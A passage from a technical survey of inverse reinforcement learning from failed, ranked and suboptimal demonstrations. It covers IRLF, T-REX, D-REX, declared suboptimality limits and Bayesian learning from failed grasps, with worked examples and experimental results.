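The table shows expected near-collisions per trip in the three-person example. The successes average 0.33.

| Updates | Ordinary IRL, α = 1 | IRLF, α = 1, λ = 1 | Ordinary IRL, α = 2 |
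|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

After two updates, the IRLF robot has less than half as many near-collisions as the robot trained by ordinary IRL with the same step size, and fewer than the demonstrator. But ordinary IRL with double the step size and no failures gets close to the final answer even sooner, so comparing the two programs after only two updates doesn't show that the robot learned anything from the failures.

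Failures could have a lasting effect if the policy didn't have to match the successes exactly. Suppose its average number of near-collisions per trip only had to be within 0.1 of the successes' average. Maximizing entropy alone would give the most random policy in that range, which averages 0.43. Adding the failure term with λ = 0.5 would give a policy at the other end of the range, which averages 0.23.

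A newer method gives up exact matching altogether. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, minimize

D(d^π‖d^G) − c·D(d^π‖d^B),

where d^π, d^G and d^B describe how often the learner, the good demonstrator and the bad demonstrator take each action in each state. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. They prove that this objective is convex as long as c is at most 1, so the pull towards good behaviour carries at least as much weight as the push away from bad behaviour. Both terms contain the same curved expression in d^π, and subtracting a fraction c of it leaves the rest. In IRLF, the two terms have different shapes, so the safe range for λ depends on the task.

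In the three-person example, the good demonstrator squeezes past one person in nine and the bad one past five in nine. With c = 0, the learner copies the good demonstrator, but with c = 0.5 it ends up squeezing past only one person in 81. The method learns a policy without first fitting weights to a fixed list of features, and it uses a large unlabelled dataset as well as the two small labelled ones. Hoang and colleagues warn that other measures of difference may not preserve convexity.

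### Simulated navigation

Shiarlis and colleagues first tested IRLF on a grid where a robot has to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle. Twenty binary features encode the robot's horizontal and vertical distances from the target and the obstacle, with five ranges for each distance. They wrote two reward functions by hand, one for the successful demonstrator and one for the failed one. Each demonstrator followed the maximum-entropy policy for its own reward, so the failed demonstrator was competently pursuing a bad goal.

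They then compared ordinary IRL with two versions of IRLF, one that kept λ fixed and one that gradually lowered it. All three learned from demonstrations that began in five start states, the same five for successes and failures. They then ran each learned policy from other start states and measured its value under the two hand-written rewards. A good policy scores high under the success reward and low under the failure reward.

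Three scenarios varied the relation between the two goals:

- **Contrasting.** The successful demonstrator seeks the target and avoids the obstacle, and the failed one seeks the obstacle.
- **Overlapping.** The failed demonstrator seeks both the obstacle and the target.
- **Complementary.** The successful demonstrator cares only about the target, and the failed one only about hitting the obstacle.

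The table gives the outcomes for these scenarios and for the two later tasks.

| Task | Runs | Iterations | Success reward | Failure reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, contrasting | 20 | 60 | IRLF higher | Similar |
| Navigation, overlapping | 20 | 60 | IRLF higher | IRLF earns more by reaching the target quickly |
| Navigation, complementary | 20 | 60 | IRLF higher | IRLF lower |
| Factory | 15 | 30 | IRLF higher | IRLF lower |
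| Telepresence robot | 6 | 30 | IRLF higher | Similar |

The overlapping scenario tests the claim that IRLF can cope with failures that were partly right. The failed demonstrator also went to the target, but IRLF still learned to go there, and did so better than ordinary IRL. The failure reward also gives some credit for reaching the target, so a higher value under it is not a defect in this scenario.

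Gradually lowering λ made learning more stable in all three scenarios, but slowed it in the contrasting and complementary ones. In the overlapping scenario, it made learning faster at first, but the final value was slightly lower.

The convergence argument applies to this comparison because the start states were shared. The successful demonstrator's own weights reproduce its behaviour exactly, so they are a perfect solution for both ordinary IRL and IRLF. If both methods had reached that solution, their scores would have been equal. Apart from sampling error, the differences after 60 iterations must therefore come from how far each method had converged.

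The complementary scenario supports this reading. In it, IRLF earned even less under the failure reward than the successful demonstrator did. A robot that behaved exactly like the demonstrator would have earned the same, so IRLF had settled, at least temporarily, on different behaviour. That behaviour may well have been better, since the successful demonstrator was indifferent to the obstacle and a designer who also has recordings of collisions would probably want the robot to avoid it. But the benefit came from stopping before the successes had fully returned the policy to the demonstrator's behaviour.

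Shiarlis and colleagues also plotted the learned rewards for the contrasting scenario, with the obstacle standing still. Ordinary IRL gave a flat reward around the obstacle, while IRLF gave a low one, as in the hand-written reward. They take this as a reason to expect IRLF to generalize better to new starts and environments. They describe the rewards they obtained fairly, but the flat region may also mean that ordinary IRL had not finished learning. If the policy rarely comes near the obstacle, its average on the obstacle features differs little from the demonstrator's, so each update changes the weights of those features only slightly.

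In a further test, they raised the number of start states for the successes from 5 to 50, 200 and 2,000 while keeping 5 for the failures. They measured how far each policy's value fell short of the demonstrator's after 60 iterations. IRLF kept its advantage throughout. If the failures had helped mainly by supplying information missing from a few successes, they should have become nearly redundant with 2,000 start states. Slow progress by ordinary IRL would explain the result more easily, since additional demonstrations don't help it improve more in 60 iterations.

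### The factory and the telepresence robot

The factory task is a standard planning benchmark in which an agent shapes, cleans, paints and joins two parts, A and B. It has 512 states and ten actions, and some operations can go wrong and damage a part. Five features record whether A is clean, B is clean, A is painted, B is painted and the parts are joined. The success reward weights these features 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and the failure reward weights them 1, −0.1, 0.4, 0 and −2. The failed demonstrator therefore tries to clean and paint part A but avoids joining the parts.

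IRLF came very close to the value of the original policy under the success reward and did better than ordinary IRL on both measures. The successes in this experiment came from the optimal policy rather than a maximum-entropy one. If that policy always picked the best action, no finite weights could match it exactly, just as none could match the delivery robot's arrivals. The weights would keep growing, and a comparison at 30 iterations would again measure how far each method had progressed by then.

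The telepresence robot experiment used 47 expert and 59 staged trajectories, and its reward had 1,401 binary features for the robot's position and orientation relative to the target and to the person it should avoid. The true reward was unknown, so Shiarlis and colleagues could not use it to measure a policy's value. They considered visual inspection and task-specific measures, which earlier researchers had used, but found neither entirely satisfactory.

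They instead ran ordinary IRL twice, once on the expert trajectories and once on the bad ones, and treated the two learned rewards as the true ones. Sample trajectories from the first reward looked human-like, and those from the second showed inappropriate behaviour. Artificial demonstrators then followed these rewards, as they had followed the hand-written ones in the grid task, and the competing methods learned from their demonstrations. The people's recordings affected the comparison only through the two rewards.

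IRLF did substantially better under the success reward, whether λ was fixed or gradually reduced. With λ fixed, its performance oscillated before converging. All methods scored about equally low under the failure reward, which suggests that imitating good behaviour was enough to avoid bad behaviour in this task.

The experiment used the output of ordinary IRL as the truth, so the correct answer was, by construction, a reward that ordinary IRL had already found from successes alone. Ordinary IRL still did worse than IRLF, although this choice might seem to favour it. The experiment can show that IRLF gets closer to such a reward in 30 iterations, but not that failed demonstrations reveal something about people's preferences that the successful ones missed, because any such information would have been absent from the reward used as the standard. Shiarlis and colleagues did not run a learned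 policy on the robot itself, leaving that for future work.

### What would separate the explanations

The gains appear in all the tasks, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one simulation, but their cause remains unclear. Shiarlis and colleagues compared the methods after the same number of iterations, and they report no test of ordinary IRL with a larger step size, with momentum or with enough iterations to converge. Any of these changes might make ordinary IRL perform as well.

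The experiments also leave open whether the content of the failures matters. Only IRLF received a second dataset, and no control was given an uninformative one. The researchers could have replaced the failures with random behaviour from the same start states. If IRLF had still done better than ordinary IRL, the extra speed would have been the likely cause. If it had lost its advantage, that would have meant the particular mistakes in the failures mattered, at least in the early updates.

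It's also unclear how far the results extend to accidental failures. The failed demonstrators in these tests pursued a consistent bad goal, so their average feature counts were very different from those of the successes. Xie and colleagues, by contrast, collected 163 successful and 77 failed robot grasps from people controlling a virtual robot, all of whom were trying to succeed. The failed attempts closely resembled the successful ones until the last few steps, when the fingers touched the object slightly off a stable grip. This difference may be tiny when averaged over a whole attempt, and w^F would be tiny too unless a feature measured the final grip directly.

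Failed attempts can also miss in opposite directions. Grollman and Billard's 2011 method requires a person to sort failed attempts into overshoots and undershoots, according to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). IRLF has no such step. If half of the failed throws in a ball game went too far and half fell short, their average distance could equal that of the successful throws, in which case the failure weight on distance would be close to zero.

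### Later use and criticism

In 2018, Pan and colleagues tested their neural-network version of IRLF on three grid worlds, the largest 32 by 32, and a car-parking task. A person chose the subgoals that separate the stages of the task, such as a doorway between two rooms, but a shortest-path algorithm generated the demonstrations. They measured how many steps the robot needed for a test task after a given amount of demonstration.

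Their system generally needed less demonstration data than ordinary maximum-entropy IRL to reach the same performance, and in the parking task it came close to the best possible result. A variant with randomly chosen subgoals worked on the 12 by 12 grid but not on the 16 by 16 grid. On the largest grid, a variant without subgoals did slightly better at first.

Pan and colleagues write that the failures improved the learned reward, but they never tested their system with only the failure term removed. Their system also differed from ordinary IRL by using subgoals and requesting new demonstrations where the robot struggled. All methods used the same learning rate and number of iterations, and Pan and colleagues suggest that ordinary IRL did worse because it had more data to learn from and may have needed more iterations. The result provides good evidence for well-chosen subgoals but little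 evidence about the effect of the failure term.

Later researchers have mostly criticized the inputs IRLF needs. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations* says IRLF applies when someone has labelled the successes and failures and the reward is linear in known features. Its own method learns from rankings of demonstrations instead. Xie and colleagues object that earlier methods for learning from failure, including IRLF, either rely on explicitly specified features or handle only small state or action spaces. Their own method learns the features. They report a large improvement over existing methods at grasping, but their plots don't include IRLF, so the experiment doesn't show which method uses failures better.

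Other critics think IRLF discards too much detail about what went wrong. *TW-CRL* (2025) states that IRLF "does not fully analyze failure patterns", and its own method adds information about when events happen in successful and failed attempts. In IRLF, an event has the same effect on μ̃^F whether it comes first or last.

MacGlashan, Gopalan and colleagues, in *Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the user label individual steps as well as the whole attempt. In their example, a robot crosses a grid in eight steps and reaches the goal, but steps on one forbidden cell on the way. The user marks the attempt as a success and that one step as bad. From this single recording, their program learned to reach the goal while avoiding the forbidden cells. They argue that IRLF and score-based methods would need two recordings to teach the same behaviour, one good and one bad. They didn't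 run those methods on the example, but IRLF does have to place the whole recording in either D or F, so the user can't show it which step was the mistake.

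## Using suboptimal demonstrations

A recording can fall short of the best behaviour in several ways, most of which a single label doesn't distinguish. S2 is a clumsy success, in which the robot delivered but had one near-collision. F3 is a near miss, with one more near-collision than S2. Some failures are deliberate, as when the driver steered the simulated telepresence robot into people. Archives also contain mediocre, unlabelled runs.

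The clumsy success is the most useful of the six delivery trips because its comparisons with F2 and F3 imply all the other comparisons. If S1 and S3 were the only successes, the labels would require only w₁ > 0 and w₂ < 0. A quarter of all weight directions would then fit the labels, instead of an eighth, and the reward for an arrival could be any fraction of the penalty for a near-collision.

The near miss, F3, helps to locate the threshold. Among trips that arrive, S2 and F3 show that the threshold lies between one and two near-collisions. If F1 replaced F3, it could lie anywhere between one and three.

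Accidental and deliberate failures differ in what the demonstrator was trying to do. The people whose grasps Xie and colleagues recorded all wanted to succeed, so most of each failed attempt shows how to approach the object. A driver who deliberately heads straight for a bystander gives no such guidance on how to drive. An unlabelled run gives a classifier no target to fit, so the learner needs some other information about the run's quality.

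### Going beyond the best demonstration

A policy that matches the successful trajectories on average also copies their flaws. Planning for the highest reward can remove these flaws, but only if the learned weight on the relevant feature has the right sign. In maximum-entropy imitation, that sign depends on how the successful trajectories compare with random behaviour.

In the earlier example, the robot meets three people per trip and a random policy averages 1.5 near-collisions. If a lenient supervisor passes trips with two near-collisions and fails trips with three, and every successful trip had two, then matching the successes requires σ(w₂) = 2/3. This gives w₂ = +0.69, and a planner using this weight would seek out near-collisions. A classifier that compares the passed trips with the failed ones learns a negative w₂ instead. A planner using that weight would wait for all three people,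 even though the robot never did so in the demonstrations.

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations* draws the same distinction. Standard IRL looks for a reward that justifies the demonstrations, while the paper's method looks for one that explains why some are better than others. As described, IRLF still matches the expected feature counts of the successes, so its target remains the average success.

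A linear reward fitted to success or failure labels can favour behaviour better than any demonstration because it extrapolates trends. If it scores two near-collisions above three, it also scores zero above two. The labels contain no evidence about whether the trend continues beyond the demonstrations.

### What an ordering adds

The labels on the six trips give nine comparisons, since each of the three successes ranks above each of the three failures. They imply that an arrival outweighs one near-collision. If the judge also ranks F3 above F2, then w₁ + 2w₂ > 0, so an arrival outweighs two near-collisions. This ranking excludes weights such as (10, −9), which the labels alone allowed.

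Ranking F2 above F1 as well would mean that an arrival is worth less than three near-collisions. The possible directions of w would then span 8 degrees, compared with 27 after the first ranking and 45 from the labels alone. A judge using the weights (10, −3) would rank F1 above F2. That ranking raises the lower limit on the value of an arrival to three near-collisions but sets no upper limit, because none of the recorded trips has enough near-collisions to be worse than staying at the depot.

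An ordering gives more information than labels but less than scores, which also show how far apart two trips are. However, an ordering is less sensitive than scores to how the judge uses a numerical scale.

### Fitting a reward to ranked demonstrations

The method in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations* is called T-REX. Write τᵢ ≺ τⱼ if the judge ranks τⱼ above τᵢ. For a linear reward, the T-REX loss is

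L(w) = −Σ log [exp(w·Φ(τⱼ)) / (exp(w·Φ(τᵢ)) + exp(w·Φ(τⱼ)))],

with one term for each pair τᵢ ≺ τⱼ. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(w·Φ(τⱼ)) turns each term into −log σ(w·(Φ(τⱼ) − Φ(τᵢ))). This is logistic regression on differences in feature counts. The threshold b cancels, and so does any feature that is the same in both trips. The loss is convex, but if some weights reproduce the whole ranking strictly, they can again grow without limit.

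T-REX replaces w·φ with a neural network that takes observations such as video-game screens as input, so it needs neither hand-chosen features nor a record of the demonstrator's actions. To get more training data from a few demonstrations, it compares short clips and assumes that a clip from a better trajectory is better. This assumption is sometimes wrong, because a poor trajectory can contain a good clip. Once the network is fitted, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the learned reward.

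The main test used eight Atari games. For each game, the demonstrations were 12 runs by a program at different stages of its training, ranked by their true scores. The researchers hid the score and the number of lives from the reward network. The table shows the results. For T-REX, it gives the best average from three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
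| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. Its most striking result, in Q\*bert, is weak evidence that the learned reward captured the goal of the game. That reward poorly predicted the scores of runs better than the demonstrations, and the policy scored by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a decisive result. The evidence is better in games such as Breakout and Enduro, where the learned reward also tracked the true scores of runs that were far better than the demonstrations.

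The rankings don't have to be perfect. In a simulated hopping task, T-REX tolerated about 15% of pairs being in the wrong order. When online workers ranked the Atari runs, 63% to 88% of their pairwise judgements were correct, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. With correctly ranked recordings of novice human players, it beat the best human run in three of five games.

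### Ranking runs that nobody has judged

In another test, the T-REX researchers ranked a program's runs by when they occurred in its training, assuming that later runs were better. In most cases, the resulting policies performed about as well as those learned from true rankings. An archive of unlabelled mediocre runs may have no such order. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, a method for generating ranked runs from unranked demonstrations. D-REX trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then runs it with increasing amounts of random noise in its actions. It ranks the runs with less noise above those with more and passes the ranking to T-REX. The method assumes that the demonstrator is better than random and that more noise makes behaviour worse.

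D-REX surpassed the demonstrator on some simulated-robot and Atari tasks without any human judgement. For linear rewards, however, rankings based on added noise often determine the signs of the weights better than their sizes. Suppose the copied delivery policy averages (1, 1/3) and a noisy version averages (0.8, 1.2). Ranking the copied policy higher requires 0.2w₁ − 0.87w₂ > 0, which holds for every positive w₁ and negative w₂. The ranking can't determine how many near-collisions an arrival is worth. A fitting program would still return a specific number, but that number would reflect how the noise affected each feature.

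Brown and colleagues also prove when a learned reward is sure to lead to better behaviour than the demonstrations. Let e be the largest error in the learned reward for any state, and let ε_Φ be the largest difference on any feature between the learned policy's feature expectation and that of the truly best policy. If the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, a sufficient condition is

demonstrator's suboptimality gap > ε_Φ + 2e/(1 − γ).

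With γ = 0.95 and e = 0.01, the last term is 0.4. A poor demonstrator is easier to beat because it leaves more room for error. The theorem explains why extrapolation can work, but a learner can't check the condition because e and ε_Φ depend on the unknown true reward.

Each comparison restricts w to a half-space, one side of a plane through zero. Brown and colleagues calculate that log₂(1/(1 − x)) random half-spaces remove a fraction x of the possible weights, so four would remove 90%. This assumes that each comparison halves the remaining set of weights. Real comparisons are all consistent with the same true weights, so later ones are often already implied by earlier ones. With two features and comparisons in random directions, the expected share left after k comparisons is 1/(k + 1), so removing an expected 90% takes nine.

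### Declaring how bad each demonstrator can be

Rankings are less natural when demonstrators are about equally good but have different weaknesses. Kim and colleagues instead use a limit on each demonstrator's suboptimality gap. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) showed that adding suboptimal experts to an optimal one can greatly reduce the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues build on this work but don't use an optimal expert.

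They describe behaviour by its occupancy d, the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. The reward r is a vector with one entry per pair, and the value of the behaviour is r·d. The suboptimality gap is

G(r, d) = max r·d′ − r·d,

where the maximum is over every achievable occupancy d′. If demonstrator k has a declared limit εₖ, the learner keeps the rewards that satisfy G(r, dₖ) ≤ εₖ for every k. Each limit is equivalent to a list of linear constraints, r·(d′ − dₖ) ≤ εₖ for every achievable d′.

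For example, suppose two delivery drivers can always make a clean delivery. The weights are scaled so that w₁ + |w₂| = 1, with w₁ positive and w₂ negative. The best value per trip is then w₁.

- Ana always arrives but has a near-collision on one trip in three. Her gap is |w₂|/3. If it is at most 0.1, then |w₂| ≤ 0.3 and w₁ ≥ 0.7.
- Ben never has a near-collision but arrives on only four trips in five. His gap is 0.2w₁. If it is at most 0.15, then w₁ ≤ 0.75.

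Together, the two limits imply that an arrival is worth between 2.3 and 3 near-collisions, even though neither driver is optimal. This range depends heavily on the declared limits. If both were twice as large, Ben's would exclude nothing, and Ana's would imply only that an arrival is worth at least two thirds of a near-collision.

A computer can't list a constraint for every possible policy, but it doesn't have to. Kim and colleagues introduce one number v(s) per state and require

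v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s,a,s′) v(s′)

for every action. These inequalities make v at least as large as the best achievable value from each state. The limit for demonstrator k then becomes (1 − γ)·v₀ − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ, where v₀ is the average of v over the starting states. Everything is linear in r and v, so standard software can solve the problem. An additional demonstrator excludes some reward exactly when its declared limit is smaller than the largest gap that any remaining reward assigns to it.

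### Two recovery guarantees

Let d* be the occupancy of the truly optimal policy, which nobody has recorded. Kim and colleagues ask how far d* can be from optimal under the rewards that remain. They scale rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, and they assume that the declared limits don't exclude any of the target rewards they want to recover. Their first theorem states that for every remaining r,

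G(r, d*) ≤ min (‖d − d*‖₁ + ε),

where (d, ε) ranges over all weighted averages of the pairs (dₖ, εₖ), and ‖d − d*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancies. If some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small average limit, every remaining reward makes the optimal policy nearly optimal. The proof uses the fact that, for a fixed reward, the gap of a mixture is the average of the individual gaps. Moving from d to d* can then change the value by at most ‖d − d*‖₁, because no reward exceeds 1.

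Their second theorem doesn't require anyone to be close to optimal. Take any wrong reward r̃ under which d* has a gap greater than δ. Suppose that for each such r̃ there is a reward r′ that makes d* optimal, and a demonstrator k with

(r̃ − r′)·(d* − dₖ) > 0  and  εₖ − δ ≤ G(r′, dₖ) ≤ εₖ.

Then G(r, d*) ≤ δ for every remaining r. The first condition means that changing the reward from r′ to r̃ favours the optimal policy over demonstrator k. The second means that demonstrator k was already close to its declared limit under r′. To see why these conditions exclude r̃, write the gap as

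G(r̃, dₖ) = G(r̃, d*) + (r̃ − r′)·(d* − dₖ) + G(r′, dₖ).

The first term exceeds δ, the second is positive and the third is at least εₖ − δ. Their sum exceeds εₖ, so r̃ violates the limit.

With this, several mediocre specialists may be as useful as one expert, but the limits must be accurate. A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward, while one that is too high may never bind. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the true gaps may be unknown, and suggest starting with high limits and lowering them while checking performance on held-out data.

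The theorems also concern only whether the optimal policy stays optimal in the same environment, and it does so even under a completely flat reward. In the example with Ana and Ben, a clean delivery is best at every allowed trade-off, so both limits together add nothing to this kind of recovery. To avoid a useless reward, Kim and colleagues choose the one that maximizes how far the demonstrators' average value exceeds that of a policy known to be much worse.

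### Where likelihood and ranking go wrong

Kim and colleagues construct cases in which two standard estimators fail, although the first theorem guarantees a nearly perfect result. One case has a single choice between two actions, and the first action is better. A good demonstrator picks the first action 99% of the time and has a declared limit of 0.01. Several bad demonstrators always pick the second action and have a limit of 1.

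The bad demonstrators' limit rules out no rewards, while the good demonstrator's limit rules out any that favour the second action by more than about 0.01. A maximum-entropy estimator instead finds the reward that makes all the choices jointly most probable. If it assumes that all demonstrators are equally consistent, three bad ones are enough to make it assign the whole reward to the wrong action. Assuming that the bad demonstrators are noisier raises the number needed but doesn't prevent the error. The proof covers estimators that fix these noise levels in advance, not methods that learn each demonstrator's reliability from the data.

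The argument against ranking uses an example with three actions. One demonstrator always picks the best action, two mediocre ones nearly always pick the second, and a bad one always picks the third. The ranking estimator receives three comparisons, which place each of the other demonstrators above the bad one. Two of these comparisons favour the second action, so the estimator assigns it the entire reward.

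However, the estimator's data omitted the two comparisons that rank the best demonstrator above the mediocre ones. If we add them, the same loss assigns the entire reward to the best action. Kim and colleagues' method used equivalent information, a declared limit of zero for the best demonstrator. The example shows that an incomplete ranking can mislead, but it's weak evidence against ranking in general.

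### Experiments with specialists

Kim and colleagues first tested their method on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals. A robot has to reach a corner, and using a portal at the right moment can shorten the trip. In one series, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal. The table shows the gap (lower is better) of the optimal policy under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

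| Demonstrators | Method | Gap with 1 | Gap with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Declared limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Specialists | Declared limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Specialists | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The specialists' result is more interesting because none of them improved on the others, yet their combined constraints nearly recovered the optimal behaviour. Kim and colleagues used the same limit, 0.1, for every demonstrator, so the method didn't require knowing each one's exact skill. The maximum-entropy baseline also treated all demonstrators as equally reliable. A version that estimated reliability might have done better in the first series, where skill varied.

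The second experiment used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and arithmetic problems that require one to five calls to tools such as addition or division. Each of five demonstrators used one tool correctly and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers then checked how often the trained model scored a correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. Their method scored the correct answer higher 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy baseline averaged 32%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

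Part of this difference probably arises because Kim and colleagues' method had more information than the baseline. It compared the demonstrators' answers with a deliberately bad one that contained "unknown" in every call, so it could learn that the placeholder was undesirable. The baseline only imitated the demonstrators, who wrote "unknown" most of the time.

### Why a failure label doesn't become a linear constraint

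A success label fits this scheme if we read it as "the gap is at most ε". The natural reading of a failure label, "the gap is at least ε", gives a very different kind of constraint.

For a fixed trajectory, the gap is the maximum of many linear functions of the reward, one for each alternative behaviour, so it is convex in the reward. The gap is below a limit when every linear function is below it, so the rewards that satisfy an upper limit form an intersection of half-spaces, which is convex. The gap is above a limit when at least one linear function is above it, so the rewards that satisfy a lower limit form a union of half-spaces, which generally isn't convex.

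For example, suppose a delivery robot stays at the depot when it could have gone to the laboratory or the kitchen, and a supervisor marks this as a failure. The two features count visits to the laboratory and to the kitchen, in that order. Staying earns 1 less than going to the laboratory under the weights (1, −1), and 1 less than going to the kitchen under (−1, 1), so both weight vectors explain the failure. Their average, (0, 0), does not explain it, because staying is then as good as going to either room.

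A linear program can't search such a set directly because it would have to handle each possible better behaviour separately, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Trying to require a minimum distance from the failures created a similar obstacle in the design of IRLF.

Naming a better trajectory solves the problem. If the supervisor adds that the robot should have gone to the laboratory, the constraint becomes

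w·(Φ(better) − Φ(failed)) ≥ m

for some margin m, and this is linear in w. Kim and colleagues allow constraints of this form between demonstrators. They also show that margins add up along a chain. If Ana beats Ben by 0.2 and Ben beats a third driver by 0.3, the best and worst behaviours must differ by at least 0.5, which excludes a flat reward.

A recorded success can serve as the better trajectory if it began in similar circumstances. The nine comparisons among the six delivery trips use successes this way. Classification avoids the problem differently, by requiring a failure to score below a threshold. The best achievable reward changes with w, but the threshold is a separate number that the learner fits, so the constraint w·Φ(τ) + b < 0 is linear in w and b. However, one threshold has to suit every trip, and a robot that started behind a locked door may fail even though it did as well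 as possible.

### Learning from failed grasps

Xie and colleagues use failures without naming better trajectories or requiring a convex set. Their method, a form of Bayesian IRL, draws random samples of the weights. Let μ(s,a) be the expected discounted feature count after taking action a in state s. If the demonstrator's action aₜ was optimal, then

w·(μ(sₜ,aₜ) − μ(sₜ,a′)) ≥ 0

for every alternative action a′. Each inequality is a half-space of possible weights. Applied to a failed grasp, the same formula gives the weights under which the failed actions would have been right.

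The method computes these half-spaces for the successful and the failed grasps. It also computes the half-spaces for the actions that the current policy would take in the same states, and measures how closely the two sets point in the same directions. The difference

ΔU = similarity to successes − similarity to failures

enters the probability of the weights, which is proportional to exp(α ΣQ + β ΔU) times a prior. Here Q = w·μ(s,a) is the value of each demonstrated action, and α and β set the strength of the two terms. A random search proposes small changes to w and tends to keep those that raise this probability. Neural networks learn the features and the policy along the way.

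Xie and colleagues avoid simply reversing the inequalities for failed grasps, which would treat every step as a mistake. They also include the failed attempts in the sum of Q, so a reward function becomes more probable if it assigns high value to the actions in those attempts. This makes sense if people nearly succeeded, but if they failed deliberately, the same term would favour reward functions that reward failure.

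Half of the 240 recorded grasps were of boxes and half of mugs, and the physics simulator labelled them automatically. The table shows the mean squared error in reward between the learned grasps and successful human ones when the training data had two successes for every failure.

| Method | Uses failures | Boxes | Mugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues' basic version | Yes | 0.78% | 3.12% |
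| Semi-supervised IRL | Yes | 1.15% | 5.19% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | No | 3.99% | 5.77% |
| Bayesian IRL | No | 7.15% | 8.42% |

The two methods that used failures had the lowest errors. With equal numbers of successes and failures, the errors of the basic version rose to 1.30% and 5.88%. The total number of demonstrations was the same, so each added failure replaced a success, and successes were apparently more useful at that point.

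The reward used for scoring came from the successful demonstrations. It was highest in the region where successful grasps ended, lower along the rest of their paths and negative elsewhere. The experiment therefore measures how closely the robot's movements resembled people's successful grasps. Xie and colleagues do not report how often the robot's own grasps succeeded, which would be a more direct test.

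Failed attempts can also guide a search for behaviour without any learned reward. In *Donut as I do*, Grollman and Billard (2011) proposed methods that deliberately avoid repeating a person's mistakes. In the extended version, *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2012), the robot tries motions near but not identical to the failed ones, and explores more widely where the person's attempts varied more. Starting from two failed attempts each time, a robot learned to flip a foam block onto its end after 4.2 tries on average, and to launch a ball into a basket after 6.7. The program groups the recorded motions itself, so a person doesn't have to sort them into overshoots and undershoots.

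*Track-and-Complete* (2026) trains a simulated humanoid on video of a single failed human attempt, using the useful part before the failure. A vision-language model then infers what the person was trying to do and generates a reward for completing the task.

Both approaches rely on the person having tried to succeed. Searching near a failure also becomes harder as the number of adjustable quantities grows. In Grollman and Billard's harder simulated tasks, avoiding all known failures generally worked less well than searching around the person's last attempt. They concluded that the robot needed feedback on whether its attempts were improving, and suggested that an observer could grade each one as "better", "worse" or "no change".

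## How much one label per trajectory reveals

A success or failure label carries at most one bit of information, however long the trajectory is. The probability of success depends on the steps only through the total reward w·Φ(τ), so a better action at one step raises that probability only slightly. The size of the increase depends on where the total lies on the logistic curve.

Suppose a trip has 20 steps, each earning between −0.5 and 0.5, and there is no threshold. The total then lies between −10 and 10. If one step improves by 0.5 and raises the total from 0 to 0.5, the chance of success rises from 50% to 62%. If the same improvement raises the total from 9.5 to 10, the chance of failure falls from 7.5 in 100,000 to 4.5 in 100,000. A standard statistical test (5% significance, 80% power) would need about 250 trips at each total to detect the first change, and about 1.1 million at each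 total to detect the second.

The slope of the curve determines how informative a label is. At a total of z, the slope is

σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) = 1/(e^z + 2 + e^(−z)).

One label on a trip with a 50% chance of success gives as much information about the total reward as roughly three labels at 90%, or 25 labels at 99%. Linear features help because the learner uses every trip to estimate the same K weights, rather than estimating each step's reward separately. But they don't change how the information in a label depends on the chance of success.

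### Regret and optimistic exploration

So far, someone else has mostly supplied the recordings. Chatterji and colleagues study a learner that chooses its own behaviour, receives one label after each trip, and tries to succeed as often as possible while it learns. They measure its performance by regret,

R(N) = Σₜ (V* − Vₜ),

where the sum runs over N trips, V* is the best achievable probability of success, and Vₜ is that of the policy used on trip t. If regret grows more slowly than N, the average shortfall per trip goes to zero.

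Before each trip, their algorithm does the following.

1. Fit the weights ŵ to all labels so far by penalized logistic regression, and estimate the environment from counts.
2. Give each possible trajectory an optimistic success probability, σ(ŵ·Φ(τ)) + √κ·β·u(τ), capped at 1. Then add a bonus for each action that the learner has rarely tried in that state.
3. Find the policy with the highest expected optimistic probability.
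4. Run that policy once, and store the trajectory and its label.

The uncertainty of a trajectory is u(τ) = √(Φ(τ)ᵀΣ⁻¹Φ(τ)), where Σ is κ times the identity matrix plus the sum of Φ(τ)Φ(τ)ᵀ over past trajectories. This uncertainty is large when the trajectory's features point in a direction that past trajectories rarely covered. The constant κ depends on the curve's slope, and β grows slowly with the number of trajectories.

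For the six delivery trips, leaving out the identity term, the uncertainty is 0.64 for a clean delivery and 0.82 for a delivery with three near-collisions. It is 1.15 for three near-collisions and no delivery, a combination not in the data. An optimistic robot might therefore disturb people on purpose early on. The regret bound includes such trips but does not limit the harm done in any one of them.

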